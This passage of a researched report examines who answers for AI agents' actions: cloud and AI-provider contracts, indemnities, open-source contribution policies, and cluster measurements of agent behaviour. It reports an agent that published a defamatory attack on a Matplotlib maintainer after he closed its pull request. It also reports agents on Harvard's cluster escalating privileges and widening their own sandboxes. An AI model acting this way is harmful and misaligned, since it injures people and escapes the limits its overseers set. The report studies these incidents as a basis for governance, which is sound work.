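Polk Wagner, the deputy dean who maintains Penn Carey Law's *AI Resources* (last updated on 6 April 2026), offers his advice as working guidelines, not university policy. In *Agentic AI Security*, he told faculty that the school had no Penn-managed agent tools, and that they could subscribe individually and claim the money back from their research accounts. He tells them not to send identifiable student data or other confidential material to services that Penn hasn't reviewed for it. But he also recommends paid subscriptions for drafts, research and "anything touching private material", whereas Wharton's matrix would keep all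 data except those rated Low out of a commercial account.

According to Wharton, Penn now offers an enterprise version of Claude that includes Claude Code. The agent modes in ChatGPT Edu are also open to everyone in Wharton's workspace. Wagner doesn't say why the law school had nothing to offer in the spring, or how many colleagues bought their own subscriptions. His page is good evidence that a university without an approved agent may end up paying for unapproved ones, but weaker evidence that slow reviews were the cause.

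Lander's draft would close this route by forbidding employees to buy AI tools on a personal card and claim the money back. The ban stops the university from reimbursing these purchases, but it doesn't stop a lecturer from paying twenty dollars a month without claiming it back. A more useful provision in the draft lets people choose their own tools as long as they use only public information. They can then try an agent without waiting for approval, and reviewers can concentrate on uses that involve non-public data.

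Millersville's lowest tier works similarly, since telling IT about a scheduling assistant takes minutes. The objection applies most to Minnesota's rule, because each new model version sends a product back for review. Repeating the review only when an update gives an agent new data or new powers would catch most dangerous changes with far less work, although it would miss a model that behaves worse than the last one.

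## How cloud and AI providers divide responsibility with customers

A university that approves an agent service also accepts the provider's contract. Like computing centres, providers hold the account holder responsible for what happens under the account. But the customer in these contracts is usually the university rather than the researcher, which matters if an agent harms someone outside the university.

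### Security "of" the cloud and "in" the cloud

A cloud company rents out computers but doesn't control what customers do on them, so the company and its customers divide the security work under a shared responsibility model. The company secures the buildings, machines and underlying software, and customers secure whatever they put on them. Alliance Doc's *Cloud shared security responsibility model*, which covers Canada's research clouds, calls these security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud.

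Universities have adopted the model for their own services. The University of Cambridge's *The Shared Responsibility Security Model* typically makes users responsible for "anything you put on the cloud or connect to the cloud". Yale University lets people handle moderate- or high-risk data on its cloud service only if they agree to its *Spinup Shared Security Responsibility Model*.

The language model that picks an agent's commands often belongs to a third company, which a division of responsibility between cloud provider and customer doesn't cover. The customer chose and started the agent, so it seems to belong with the things the customer runs "in" the cloud. But the customer can't repair a model that misreads requests the way it can patch a faulty web server. The model's developer could repair the model, but it has a separate contract with the customer.

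### What AWS customers answer for

AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, holds customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS's own breach of its customer agreement caused it. The agreement, which AWS updated on 1 June, also treats customers as having taken any action that they permit "any person or entity" to take. An AI agent may not count as an "entity", but the clause on account activity covers it anyway.

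The customer also has to pay for whatever the agent uses. If an agent starts 50 machines at $4 an hour each on a Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, the customer owes $12,000. The AWS agreement caps most claims between the two sides, but the cap doesn't reduce this bill, and the customer can't deduct a claim against AWS from it.

The AWS Responsible AI Policy, in its version of 13 January (AWS, 2025), holds customers and their end users responsible for all "actions taken, and failures to take action" based on their use of AWS's AI services. It also requires human oversight, testing and other safeguards when customers use AI for consequential decisions, including those about educational opportunities.

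The AWS (2026) service terms, updated on 11 May, apply nearly the same sentence to a specific product, the SageMaker Data Agent. They are stricter about AgentCore Payments, a preview service that lets customers' agents pay outside sellers. Customers must test and monitor their use of it, with safeguards such as human approval where appropriate, and are "solely responsible" for any transactions and disputes.

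### What Anthropic and OpenAI customers answer for

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, have the clearest clause on agents, which covers "dots and related agentic features". Users decide what access and authority to give these agents and are responsible for what the agents do on their behalf. They must also oversee the agents in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, including by setting limits and reviewing actions. ConductAtlas, a service that automatically tracks contract changes, describes dots as autonomous agents in its *Provision record* and dates the new responsibilities to 30 September. The clause doesn't name Codex, though "related agentic features" probably includes it.

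Like the computing centres, OpenAI doesn't explain whether careful oversight would reduce a user's responsibility for harm.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover organisations and developers, make the customer responsible for "all activity under its account" and for judging when a person should review the output. The terms themselves have no clause on AI agents. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic commercial terms*, the version in force in October 2026 dated from 17 June 2025.

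Anthropic's terms incorporate a separate *Usage Policy*, which includes guidelines on agentic use. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of what the policy forbids, such as tracking people's online activities without notice or consent. These examples concern the purposes people use agents for. A researcher whose agent deletes a colleague's files during ordinary work probably hasn't broken the policy, but complying with it gives the researcher no added protection.

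The contracts can leave customers responsible for the effects of prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a file or web page and wrongly treats it as an instruction. Anthropic defines inputs as whatever the customer or its users submit to the service. The text of any web page an agent opens goes into the prompt, so a stranger's hidden instruction arguably becomes the customer's input. Customers must defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to their inputs. OpenAI's standard services agreement also makes the customer responsible for all input.

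### What the indemnities cover

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. All three companies offer one for claims that an AI service's output infringes intellectual property, for example because an agent reproduced part of a copyrighted program. They exclude different situations:

| Situation | AWS | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer knew or should have known of the infringement | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
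| Customer disabled or ignored filters | Excluded | Not listed | Excluded |
| Customer changed the output | Not listed | Excluded so far as the claim arises from the change | Excluded |
| Customer combined the output with other technology | Not listed | Excluded so far as the claim arises from the combination | Excluded |
| Trademark claim over use of the output | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

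Researchers often edit code that an agent writes or build it into a larger program, so the indemnity exclusions for changes and combinations matter most to them. Under OpenAI's wording, a university could lose its indemnity after a small edit, even if the copied lines were in the original output. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower and applies only if the edit is a source of the claim. OpenAI also warns that code from Codex may be subject to other people's licences, including open-source ones.

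AWS indemnifies customers only for the services on its list, most of which are its own models and products. The list leaves out the free tier of Kiro, AWS's coding tool, and the academic tier of Amazon Bio Discovery, so researchers on that academic tier get less protection than the service's other customers. AWS added two agents, DevOps Agent and Security Agent, to the list on 20 August, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). New agent features are often not covered at first, because AWS indemnifies only generally available features and OpenAI excludes beta services.

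None of these indemnities would help a lab whose agent deleted or leaked a dataset. AWS and Anthropic both provide their services "as is". AWS excludes liability for the value of customers' content, Anthropic excludes damages for lost data, and both generally cap any remaining liability at the previous 12 months' fees. A lab that pays Anthropic $300 a month could recover at most $3,600, and probably nothing for the data itself.

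Customers must also indemnify providers, though the scope varies. AWS customers must cover the company against any third-party claim concerning their use of its services, and the liability cap doesn't apply to this obligation. Anthropic requires indemnity only for claims about customers' inputs and claims that arise when customers break its usage policy or certain other restrictions.

### Amazon's four grades of agent

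AWS gives customers more help with preventing harm than with covering its costs. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which AWS published on 21 November 2025, grades systems by agency and autonomy. Agency is what an agent may do, such as which systems it can reach and change. Autonomy is how far it can decide and act without a person. Wharton uses both definitions in its guidelines for agents.

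The matrix has four grades, or scopes, which AWS illustrates with an agent that helps to arrange a meeting. It asks for more controls at each one:

| Scope | What the agent does | Identity | Records | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Finds free times; a person books the meeting | Logins for user and service; read-only access | Activity logs | Fixed steps and quotas |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Proposes a time and books it after approval | Also verifies the person who approves | Recommendations and human decisions | Enforced approval; temporary extra access |
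| 3. Supervised agency | Books the best time without asking | Also a login for the agent and delegated authority | Every action, with the agent's reasoning | Sandboxed tools; checks while the agent runs |
| 4. Full agency | Notices in meeting notes that people agreed to meet, and books it unasked | Continuous verification of the agent | Continuous logging and analysis of behaviour | Anomaly detection and automatic containment |

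BriCS's arrangement for Isambard, in which an agent suggests commands for the user to run, fits Scope 1. The supervised agents that Arizona permits are in Scope 2, and the agent that spent ten weeks on Safdar and Saadeldin's experiments is in Scope 3. An agent that started automatically whenever a cluster job failed and repaired the job would be in Scope 4.

AWS argues that human oversight doesn't shrink as agents gain autonomy, because people approve fewer actions but have to do more auditing and build more complicated controls. For Scope 3, AWS also recommends automatic kill switches and a record of normal behaviour to compare the agent against. A researcher can choose a sandbox but can hardly build the other safeguards on a cluster that someone else runs, so most of the Scope 3 work there would fall to the computing centre.

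A weakness of the matrix is that its four scopes raise autonomy and agency together, although AWS accepts that an agent can be high in one and low in the other. An agent that can only submit jobs, choosing four numbers within fixed ranges, has high autonomy if nobody approves the jobs, but very little agency. It doesn't fit Scope 2, which requires human approval, and the controls in Scope 3 are meant for agents that can change several systems.

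The advice for Scope 4 is also a little inconsistent. It includes "self-adjusting boundaries", but AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a shorter version, says these agents must never operate outside their designed purpose. Elsewhere on its security blog, AWS calls for fully specified, deterministic controls outside the agent. That seems safer for a machine that hundreds of people share.

### A leak of hospital data

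Suppose a university buys Claude through AWS, and a researcher's agent puts a partner hospital's patient records in a public code repository while publishing an analysis. The hospital wants the university to pay for notifying its patients.

The university can't easily pass the claim to AWS, because AWS puts its Claude Platform service under Anthropic's commercial terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* likewise sets out Anthropic's terms for customers who use its models through Bedrock, another AWS service. Anthropic's indemnity doesn't cover the claim, because the claim isn't about intellectual property. If the hospital also sued AWS, the university would probably have to cover AWS's losses.

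A university may be able to negotiate a better contract. Wharton requires a contract review before anyone uses an agent service with data classified above Low. It mostly asks for contractual protections for the university's data, such as a ban on using it to train models. These protections make a leak by the provider less likely, but they don't require the provider to pay for an agent's mistake.

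Campus policy then makes the researcher accountable to the university. Wharton wants training to cover "the liability they personally adopt", but doesn't specify what that liability is. The university could suspend the researcher's access or start disciplinary proceedings. But if the hospital supplied the records under an agreement with the university, the hospital would most likely seek compensation from the university.

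The university must therefore pay the financial claim, unless some other rule lets it recover the money from the researcher. The blame passes from the university to the researcher, who cannot pass it to anyone else. A rule that the account holder answers for everything is thus a fairly good description of who is blamed but a bad one of who pays.

The university is not a party to the contract for a personal subscription. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective from 8 October, are an agreement between Anthropic and the individual, and the indemnity in the commercial terms doesn't cover consumer accounts. When a school lets staff buy their own subscriptions and claim the money back, as Penn's law school did, each staff member is the customer, even though the school pays the fee.

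### Isambard's version

BriCS applies the cloud model to a supercomputer. Its *Shared Responsibility Model*, an undated page that doesn't mention agents, makes the centre responsible for securing the infrastructure and users responsible for securing their data and applications. Users must also monitor these for security incidents and respond in good time.

The contract for using Isambard, the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* (also undated), departs from the usual rule at computing centres by making the user's institution responsible for all activities under the account, authorised or not. In the contract, "you" means the institution. A researcher who clicks to accept enters into the contract on the institution's behalf and guarantees that they have the authority to do so, which a doctoral student may well not have. RCAC and NERSC, by contrast, name only the user on their pages about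 agents.

Much of Bristol's wording closely matches AWS's, but it leaves out the exception for activity caused by the provider's own breach. The institution must also indemnify Bristol against outsiders' claims about the institution's use of the system. Bristol accepts no liability for lost data and generally limits its total liability to £1,000. It may also halt any program to protect the system or other users' work. The low limit is easier to defend than a cloud company's, because Isambard normally serves projects with public research grants and forbids commercial use.

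The cloud model fits a cluster less well for controlling an agent. A cloud customer administers what it rents, so it can give an agent a separate identity with only the permissions the agent needs. Most cluster users can't do this. Isambard allows sub-accounts, but only for employees of organisations named on the project's grant, so a project that wanted to follow AWS's advice for Scope 3 couldn't create one for an agent.

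Centres that let agents run commands give their users the same responsibilities as a cloud customer, but not the same powers to limit what an agent can do. BriCS largely avoids this problem by telling users to run every command themselves.

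## How research software groups treat code contributed by agents

Computing centres and cloud companies issue the accounts that agents use, so they know whom to suspend or bill. Open-source software projects usually don't issue accounts. Most accept pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project's code, from anyone with an account on GitHub, a site that hosts code. A maintainer, often a volunteer, reviews each request. An agent can open a pull request from a machine that nobody at the project knows about.

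An agent that can only submit code for review can't delete the project's files or overload its computers, but it can use up the reviewers' time. It might write a change in minutes that takes a maintainer an evening to check. The *AI Policy* of JuMP, a package for mathematical optimisation, lists reviewing new code and supporting existing features as the developers' two biggest bottlenecks. The developers may therefore close a large pull request that nobody discussed beforehand, even if the code is correct and useful.

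*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) explains that open-source projects traditionally expected contributors to put in their own effort in return for a reviewer's attention. Agents disrupt this exchange. LLVM, a large compiler project, managed without a formal policy on nuisance contributions until language models increased the number of such contributions during 2025, according to LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*.

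### What projects ask of contributors

Hora and colleagues classified 281 AI policies, mainly from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. They also conclude that projects still largely forbid autonomous agents. They counted only 26 explicit bans, but better evidence for this conclusion is that two-thirds of the policies require substantial human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code, and only three accept full automation.

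Several scientific projects explicitly rule out autonomous agents. The table compares some of them with two large projects outside science. The pages are undated, and the Linux kernel's rules are as of November 2026.

| Project | May an agent submit code by itself? | What contributors must disclose | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy and SciPy | No | Which tools they used, how, and which code or text is AI-generated | Check, understand and explain the code |
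| Matplotlib | No, and it may not open issues or comment | Whether they used AI, and how | Understand the code fully and verify the approach |
| JuMP | No | Their use of AI | Check the code |
| LLVM | No | Which tool they used | Read and review everything first, then answer questions |
| Linux kernel | No | Nothing | Review the code, sign for it and take full responsibility |

The scientific projects' policies agree partly because some are based on others. NumPy's *AI Policy* is largely based on SciPy's *AI Policy*, which is largely based on the policy of SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. JuMP's clause on agents has almost the same wording. silx's *Policy on generative AI*, for a package used with X-ray data, openly follows NumPy's. The forum post *Proposal for SciPy to adopt the same AI policy as SymPy* argued that borrowing a policy would spare SciPy a long debate. Cock (2026),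 in *Biopython and AI PRs*, expected NumPy's policy to become a role model for Python libraries. Shared wording is convenient for people who contribute to several projects, but it mostly reflects one group's judgement.

Other groups have similar rules. In a mailing-list thread that includes Matthew's *Policy on AI-generated code*, a scikit-learn developer said the project had added a note about "fully automated tools" to its FAQ. MNE-Python, which researchers use to analyse brain recordings, bars pull requests and issues from such tools. The *AI Tool Use Policy* of Numba, a compiler for numerical Python code, bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval. The Carpentries, which teaches researchers to program, forbids contributions by agents and considers them a significant security risk.

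These rules are much looser than Arizona's ban on autonomous workflows, because they restrict the submission rather than the work before it. A researcher could let an agent work on a NumPy bug overnight, then check the result and submit it with a disclosure.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* sets out this division of labour in detail. An assistant that looks for bugs must try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix, build and test it, identify the right maintainers and state what it couldn't verify. It must then hand everything to a person and "must never send anything itself". The person certifies their right to submit the code by adding a line beginning "Signed-off-by", which an agent may not add.

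NumPy and SciPy make the submitter responsible for any copyright infringement in AI-generated code. Few contributors could check for infringement properly, since they would have to recognise code the model had copied from a project they had never seen.

Projects usually reject contributions that break their rules. NumPy, SciPy and JuMP reject any pull request without the required disclosure. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* also lets maintainers ban people who harm the project through irresponsible use of AI or report them to GitHub. Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* let maintainers block anyone who repeatedly opens unproductive pull requests, whether or not they used AI. All these penalties apply to a GitHub account, and in February 2026 Matplotlib had to deal with an account whose owner it couldn't identify.

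### The Matplotlib episode

On 10 February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request on Matplotlib, Python's most popular plotting library, which has about 130 million downloads a month. The agent used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, the agent platform that Helsinki later banned from its devices. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, the agent proposed replacing one NumPy function with a faster alternative in a few places. It cited benchmarks in which the alternative took 24% less time in one case and 36% less in another.

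Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, closed a pull request from an AI agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that he had discovered the improvement himself, and the benchmarks for it came from the project. He had spent longer measuring the improvement and describing the solution than he would have needed to make the change. He left it undone as a "good first issue", an easy task for someone new to the project. Matplotlib also required any new code to have a human who could show that they understood it.

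The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words on its own website. Willison (2026) notes in *12th February 2026* that it linked to the post from the closed pull request. In his first account of the attack, which Longterm Wiki has archived, Shambaugh writes that the agent searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy, speculated that he was insecure and feared competition, and presented invented details as fact. It also looked up personal information about him online and used it in its argument.

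404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes a passage in which the agent complained that the maintainer had rejected its code because it was an AI, not because the code was faulty. After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed gain depended too much on the machine to be worth having, so they wouldn't have merged the change anyway.

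Shambaugh, the target of the agent's attack, roughly estimates that a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its post. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations he had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) quotes another of his worries, that an AI system screening a future job application might find the attack and believe it.

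### The person behind the agent

The agent's operator came forward anonymously after the attack, and Shambaugh published their explanation. The operator called the project a social experiment. They had told the agent to find bugs in science-related software, fix them and open pull requests, and had it schedule most of its own work. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

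The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes the operator apologising to Shambaugh if the experiment had harmed him. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

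The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be an "asshole". Shambaugh considers the file remarkably ordinary, with none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. OpenClaw lets agents edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

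Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without anyone directing it, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was only pretending to be an agent. Part of his evidence is that the account was active on GitHub at regular intervals for 59 hours, day and night, and published the attack eight hours into that period. This makes it very likely that an agent was running the account, but is weaker evidence of who had the idea, because the operator could have sent the agent a message at any time. Much of the other evidence comes from the operator, whose story nobody can verify.

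### A responsible person nobody could find

Matplotlib's rule protected its code, since Shambaugh could close the pull request without knowing who was behind it. The rule didn't help against the attack, because holding someone responsible requires knowing who they are. Matplotlib could ban the account, but the operator could open another.

A computing centre in the same position would look up the account holder, but Matplotlib had only a username. The operator had made the agent harder to trace by giving it its own accounts and switching between models from several providers, so that no single company saw everything it did. The operator also ran it in a sandboxed virtual machine, which protected the operator's personal data from leaks but did not protect Shambaugh.

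Shambaugh wants platforms to be required to enforce rules that would identify AI agents, make operators liable for them and let others trace who owns them. GitHub is better placed than a group of volunteers to connect an account with a person. But such a system could expose contributors who use pseudonyms for good reasons, and an operator could avoid it by passing the agent's work off as their own.

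An earlier version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* asked people who used AI to understand their changes and explain why they were correct, but its section on AI didn't mention agents. The current guide forbids agents to interact with the project directly, which gives maintainers a clearer reason to close a pull request like this one. That rule wouldn't have stopped the agent from publishing its post on a website outside the project's control.

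### Requiring a person to answer for the code

A maintainer reviewing a person's code can ask why they chose one method over another, and the answer often shows whether the change deserves more time. If the person is new, the discussion may also help them become a useful contributor. LLVM therefore lets contributors use any tool they like, but treats the contributor as the author, "fully accountable" for the work. Careful people can still benefit from AI, and reviewers have a simple reason to turn away everyone else.

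Reviewers see only a username and some text, and an agent can supply both. A good explanation used to be decent evidence that the contributor understood the code, but a language model can now write one. NumPy tells people not to let AI speak for them, except for translation or grammar editing, and Hora and colleagues found that 27.8% of policies forbid AI in communication, but maintainers often can't tell whether someone has complied. Vitest, a software-testing tool, closes apparently automated pull requests after three days unless "a real person responds", but an agent might post that response too.

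The requirement still helps maintainers screen contributions, since they can close a doubtful pull request without proving who wrote it. It is much less useful when a project wants to hold someone responsible for harm that has already happened.

### Banning AI-generated code

In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) found 15 cases of a ban on AI in any contribution, including the programming language Zig and the video downloader yt-dlp. Under a complete ban, maintainers don't have to decide how much AI is too much or whether a contributor has understood the output. They also report that the photo-management project Immich asks people not to submit pull requests generated by a language model because the code tends to need a lot of back-and-forth. Maintainers can spend the time saved on contributors who may stay with the project.

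A ban on agent-written code mainly restrains honest people. Someone who edits an agent's code and doesn't mention the agent may never be caught, while a researcher who would disclose it must write the fix by hand or not contribute. A ban also affects more people as more programmers use agents. Hora and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents were used in nearly 30% of GitHub projects in early 2026, and in 76% of new ones.

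Some projects address agents directly. In their policy, the developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tell fully autonomous agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. This takes almost no effort, but agents can ignore it, as they can the instruction files that computing centres publish.

A narrower ban covering only beginners' tasks makes more sense. Matplotlib closes AI-generated pull requests on its good first issues, and silx forbids AI on issues marked as easy, because these issues are meant to teach people. An agent's solution defeats that purpose even if the code is perfect. *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI* would have gone further by barring all first-time contributors from using AI to write code. The proposal cites mypy, a checker for Python code, whose policy is otherwise neutral about AI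 but which closes newcomers' pull requests if they are mostly AI-generated. Such a rule also excludes experienced scientists who have found a real bug but are new to the project.

### Accepting agents' code with a label

A few projects welcome code from agents. OpenClaw calls AI-generated pull requests "first-class citizens" and asks only for transparency, so that reviewers know what to look for. PicoClaw's developers largely wrote it with AI, and they have contributors choose one of three labels: fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written.

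Labelling lets reviewers judge the code on its merits and gives contributors less reason to lie, provided that honesty carries no penalty. The JavaScript project Deno promises not to penalise contributors for using AI tools, but rejects pull requests when it suspects undisclosed use. Labels also leave a record, which could help if a model later turns out to make a particular kind of mistake.

Projects disagree on what a label should contain. RustPython wants the agent and model named after the words "Assisted-by" and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that coding agents commonly add. Apache Kafka accepts "Co-Authored-By", while the Requests library requires contributors to remove any line that credits a language model as co-author.

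The Linux kernel project tried labels for AI-assisted patches and dropped them within a year. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the kernel's policy to a 2025 meeting of maintainers, who agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. Under the first version, contributors were to give the model's name and version. On 1 July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* objected that this gave software companies free advertising and reviewers little useful information. In the same thread, another developer noted that at least one maintainer was already removing the labels before applying patches.

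Brauner suggested a plain label such as "Assisted-by: LLM", so that reviewers would still know to look carefully. The Linux kernel adopted that wording for a time. Another patch, to delete the whole section on attribution, appears in the records of syzbot, an automated testing service. By November the published rules no longer included a label, but they still require a human signature, which identifies the person responsible.

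Labelling AI contributions honestly doesn't reduce the number of pull requests that people have to review. The Kilo Code project, which develops a coding agent, also limits contributors to about three open pull requests at a time. This protects reviewers whether or not contributors disclose their use of AI, although an operator with several accounts could get around it.

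## Can users supervise agents closely enough to answer for them?

A maintainer who has no time to review an agent's code can close the pull request, but an account holder on a cluster has no such option because the agent's commands take effect as soon as it issues them. Centres that hold account holders responsible rely heavily on the argument that account holders can prevent harm, so FASRC tells its users to monitor their agent sessions actively. Whether users can do this depends on how fast agents work and how carefully users read what an agent asks them to approve.

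### Agents on Harvard's cluster

The best measurements come from FASRC's own cluster. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, by two FASRC staff and Harvard computer scientists, draws on logs from 7 July to 1 August 2026, when 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs. The team took a snapshot of the login nodes every five minutes, and a faster monitor checked terminal and agent processes five times a second.

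Every process on a Linux machine has a parent, the process that started it, so the team could trace commands back to their origin. The team attributed a command to an agent if the chain of parents led to a known harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, and to a person if it led to an interactive terminal with no harness along the way. It excluded all other commands. This method would have missed agents that send commands from a laptop over SSH, or mistaken them for people.

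| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per minute (median) | 3.53 | 0.17 |
| Time to revise and resubmit a job (median) | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| Jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Jobs that finished within a minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Age of processes (median) | 7.5 days | 3.6 days |
| Forced deletions per user | 100.7 | 17.8 |
| Commands to stop a process, per user | 40.1 | 3.0 |
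| Resubmitted with the same memory after running out | 3% | 40% |

An agent therefore issued a command about every 17 seconds, and a person about every six minutes.

Some of the other rows make agents look worse than they are. Agents often cancelled a job soon after reading its early output, which can save computing time. The forced deletions are uses of `rm -f`, which deletes files without asking for confirmation and so suits a program better than a person. The paper doesn't report how many of the agents' 23,655 forced deletions removed anything somebody wanted. Process age is also a poor measure of activity. People don't type continuously for 3.6 days, so many of these processes were probably idle for long periods. Agents were also much better than people at correcting a job that had run out of memory.

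A rarer kind of deletion is more worrying. Scripts often delete a directory whose name is stored in a variable, with a command such as `rm -rf $VAR/`. The variable was empty in 3.5% of its uses, so the command pointed at the top of the file system. The usual Linux version of `rm` refuses this by default, but a slightly different command could delete everything the user has permission to delete.

In about three weeks, the team also found 127 exposed API keys, which programs use to access online services. Other people on a login node can often read the full text of a running command, including any key in it. The paper discusses these keys as a risk of agents, but people also expose keys this way, and the paper does not count those separately.

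The team acknowledges that people who use agents may differ from those who don't, which could explain part of the gap. Measuring the same researchers before and after they adopted an agent would be more convincing. The monitor also misses very short commands, which the team acknowledges but doesn't expect to bias the results. However, agents run far more quick file commands than people do, so the real difference in speed may be larger. All the data come from one cluster in one summer month.

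### Whose jobs make up the 55.8%

The study's most striking figures are harder to interpret. According to the abstract, "users running coding agents" were 19.5% of observed users but accounted for 55.8% of job submissions, 29.1% of processor time and 42.7% of GPU time. The body of the paper, however, attributes the same shares to the agents themselves.

These are different claims. If a researcher keeps Claude Code open all day but submits 400 jobs by hand, those jobs count under the abstract's wording but shouldn't count under the other wording. The paper explains how the team labelled processes on login nodes, but not how it labelled jobs.

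If the abstract is right, people who used agents submitted about five times as many jobs per person as everyone else. That could be because agents submit many jobs, or because people who already ran many jobs were quicker to adopt agents.

The paper also seems to count jobs in more than one way. It reports that 1.07% of agent-submitted jobs went to the cluster's test machines, against 0.29% of human-submitted jobs, and that agents were 2.285 times overrepresented there. If every job belongs to one of these two groups, these figures imply that agents submitted about 23% of jobs, rather than 55.8%. Job arrays may explain the difference, since one submission can contain thousands of tasks. Either way, it is safer to treat the 55.8% as the share of submissions from people who use agents than as the agents' own share.

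The command rate is more useful for judging supervision, and it rests on the processes that the team did label.

### FASRC's rules and what agents did

FASRC makes the account holder responsible for an agent's actions and gives several instructions for running agents. The table lists some of these instructions alongside what the team observed.

| FASRC's instruction | What the team observed |
|---|---|
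| Never run agents with elevated privileges | Agents retried failed commands with administrator powers |
| Use a sandbox or container where possible | Agents widened their own sandboxes |
| Follow the cluster's general rules | Agents computed on login nodes, put production work on test machines and kept old files from automatic clean-up |
| Answer for any data leak | Exposed keys, and a server open to the public internet without a password |
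| Review skills before use | 16.3% of agent users ran skills, plugins, MCP servers or hooks; no figure for how many reviewed them |
| Monitor sessions actively | Agents kept working through nights and weekends |

The instructions are dated 8 July, so they were probably online for almost the whole measurement period. Publishing them didn't prevent this behaviour. But agents might have broken the rules more often if FASRC had published nothing, and the team had no similar cluster without such rules for comparison. The team also gives no counts for most of the violations, so a few careless users could have caused many of them.

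The logs also don't record whether a person approved a particular command. Some users may have watched their agent compute on a login node without knowing that this was a problem.

### The time it takes to approve every command

Suppose a researcher spends five seconds deciding whether to approve each command an agent issues. At 3.53 commands a minute, one agent would take up about 29% of the researcher's time. Three agents would take up about 88%, and four would need more time than the researcher has.

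Five seconds is enough to read a short command but hardly enough to work out which files it will change. If each decision takes ten seconds, supervising one agent takes up 59% of the researcher's time, and supervising two would take more time than the researcher has. Even with one agent, the remaining 41% is of little use because it comes in gaps of about seven seconds.

These figures apply to a rule that requires approval for every command, as Arizona's web page does if read literally. They overstate the work of answering a harness's approval prompts, because many actions don't trigger a prompt. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code can read and search files without approval, and users can pre-approve other actions.

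One approval can also cover many commands. If a researcher approves a script that starts 40 other programs, a monitor on the login node may count 40 commands even though the researcher saw only one prompt. The Harvard team didn't measure prompts, so it's unclear how many of the 3.53 commands a minute a person had the chance to refuse.

Under a rule like RCAC's, the user answers for all the commands but is asked about only some of them.

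### Approval fatigue

People also pay less attention as they get more permission prompts, which NERSC calls approval fatigue. Ross illustrates this in his slides for CHTC with an imagined exchange. A user asks for a new feature, and the agent requests permission to list the files, read them, search them, change them and test the result. The user's replies shorten from "Yes!" to a single letter. The user then turns off all the prompts, and the agent deletes the family photos and orders graphics cards.

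Judging by approval rates, this seems only a mild exaggeration. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too.

An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

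Anthropic used the results to promote a feature that replaces these prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. A researcher with ten years of data in the next directory would presumably check more carefully. But the low stakes don't explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because they were equally low throughout.

Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

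Surveys of people who use agents at work give a less extreme picture. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests, allowing more than one answer. 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible use of limited attention. These answers are self-reported, and people's actual habits are probably worse.

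Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were almost as likely to do this as the rest (61% versus 67%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

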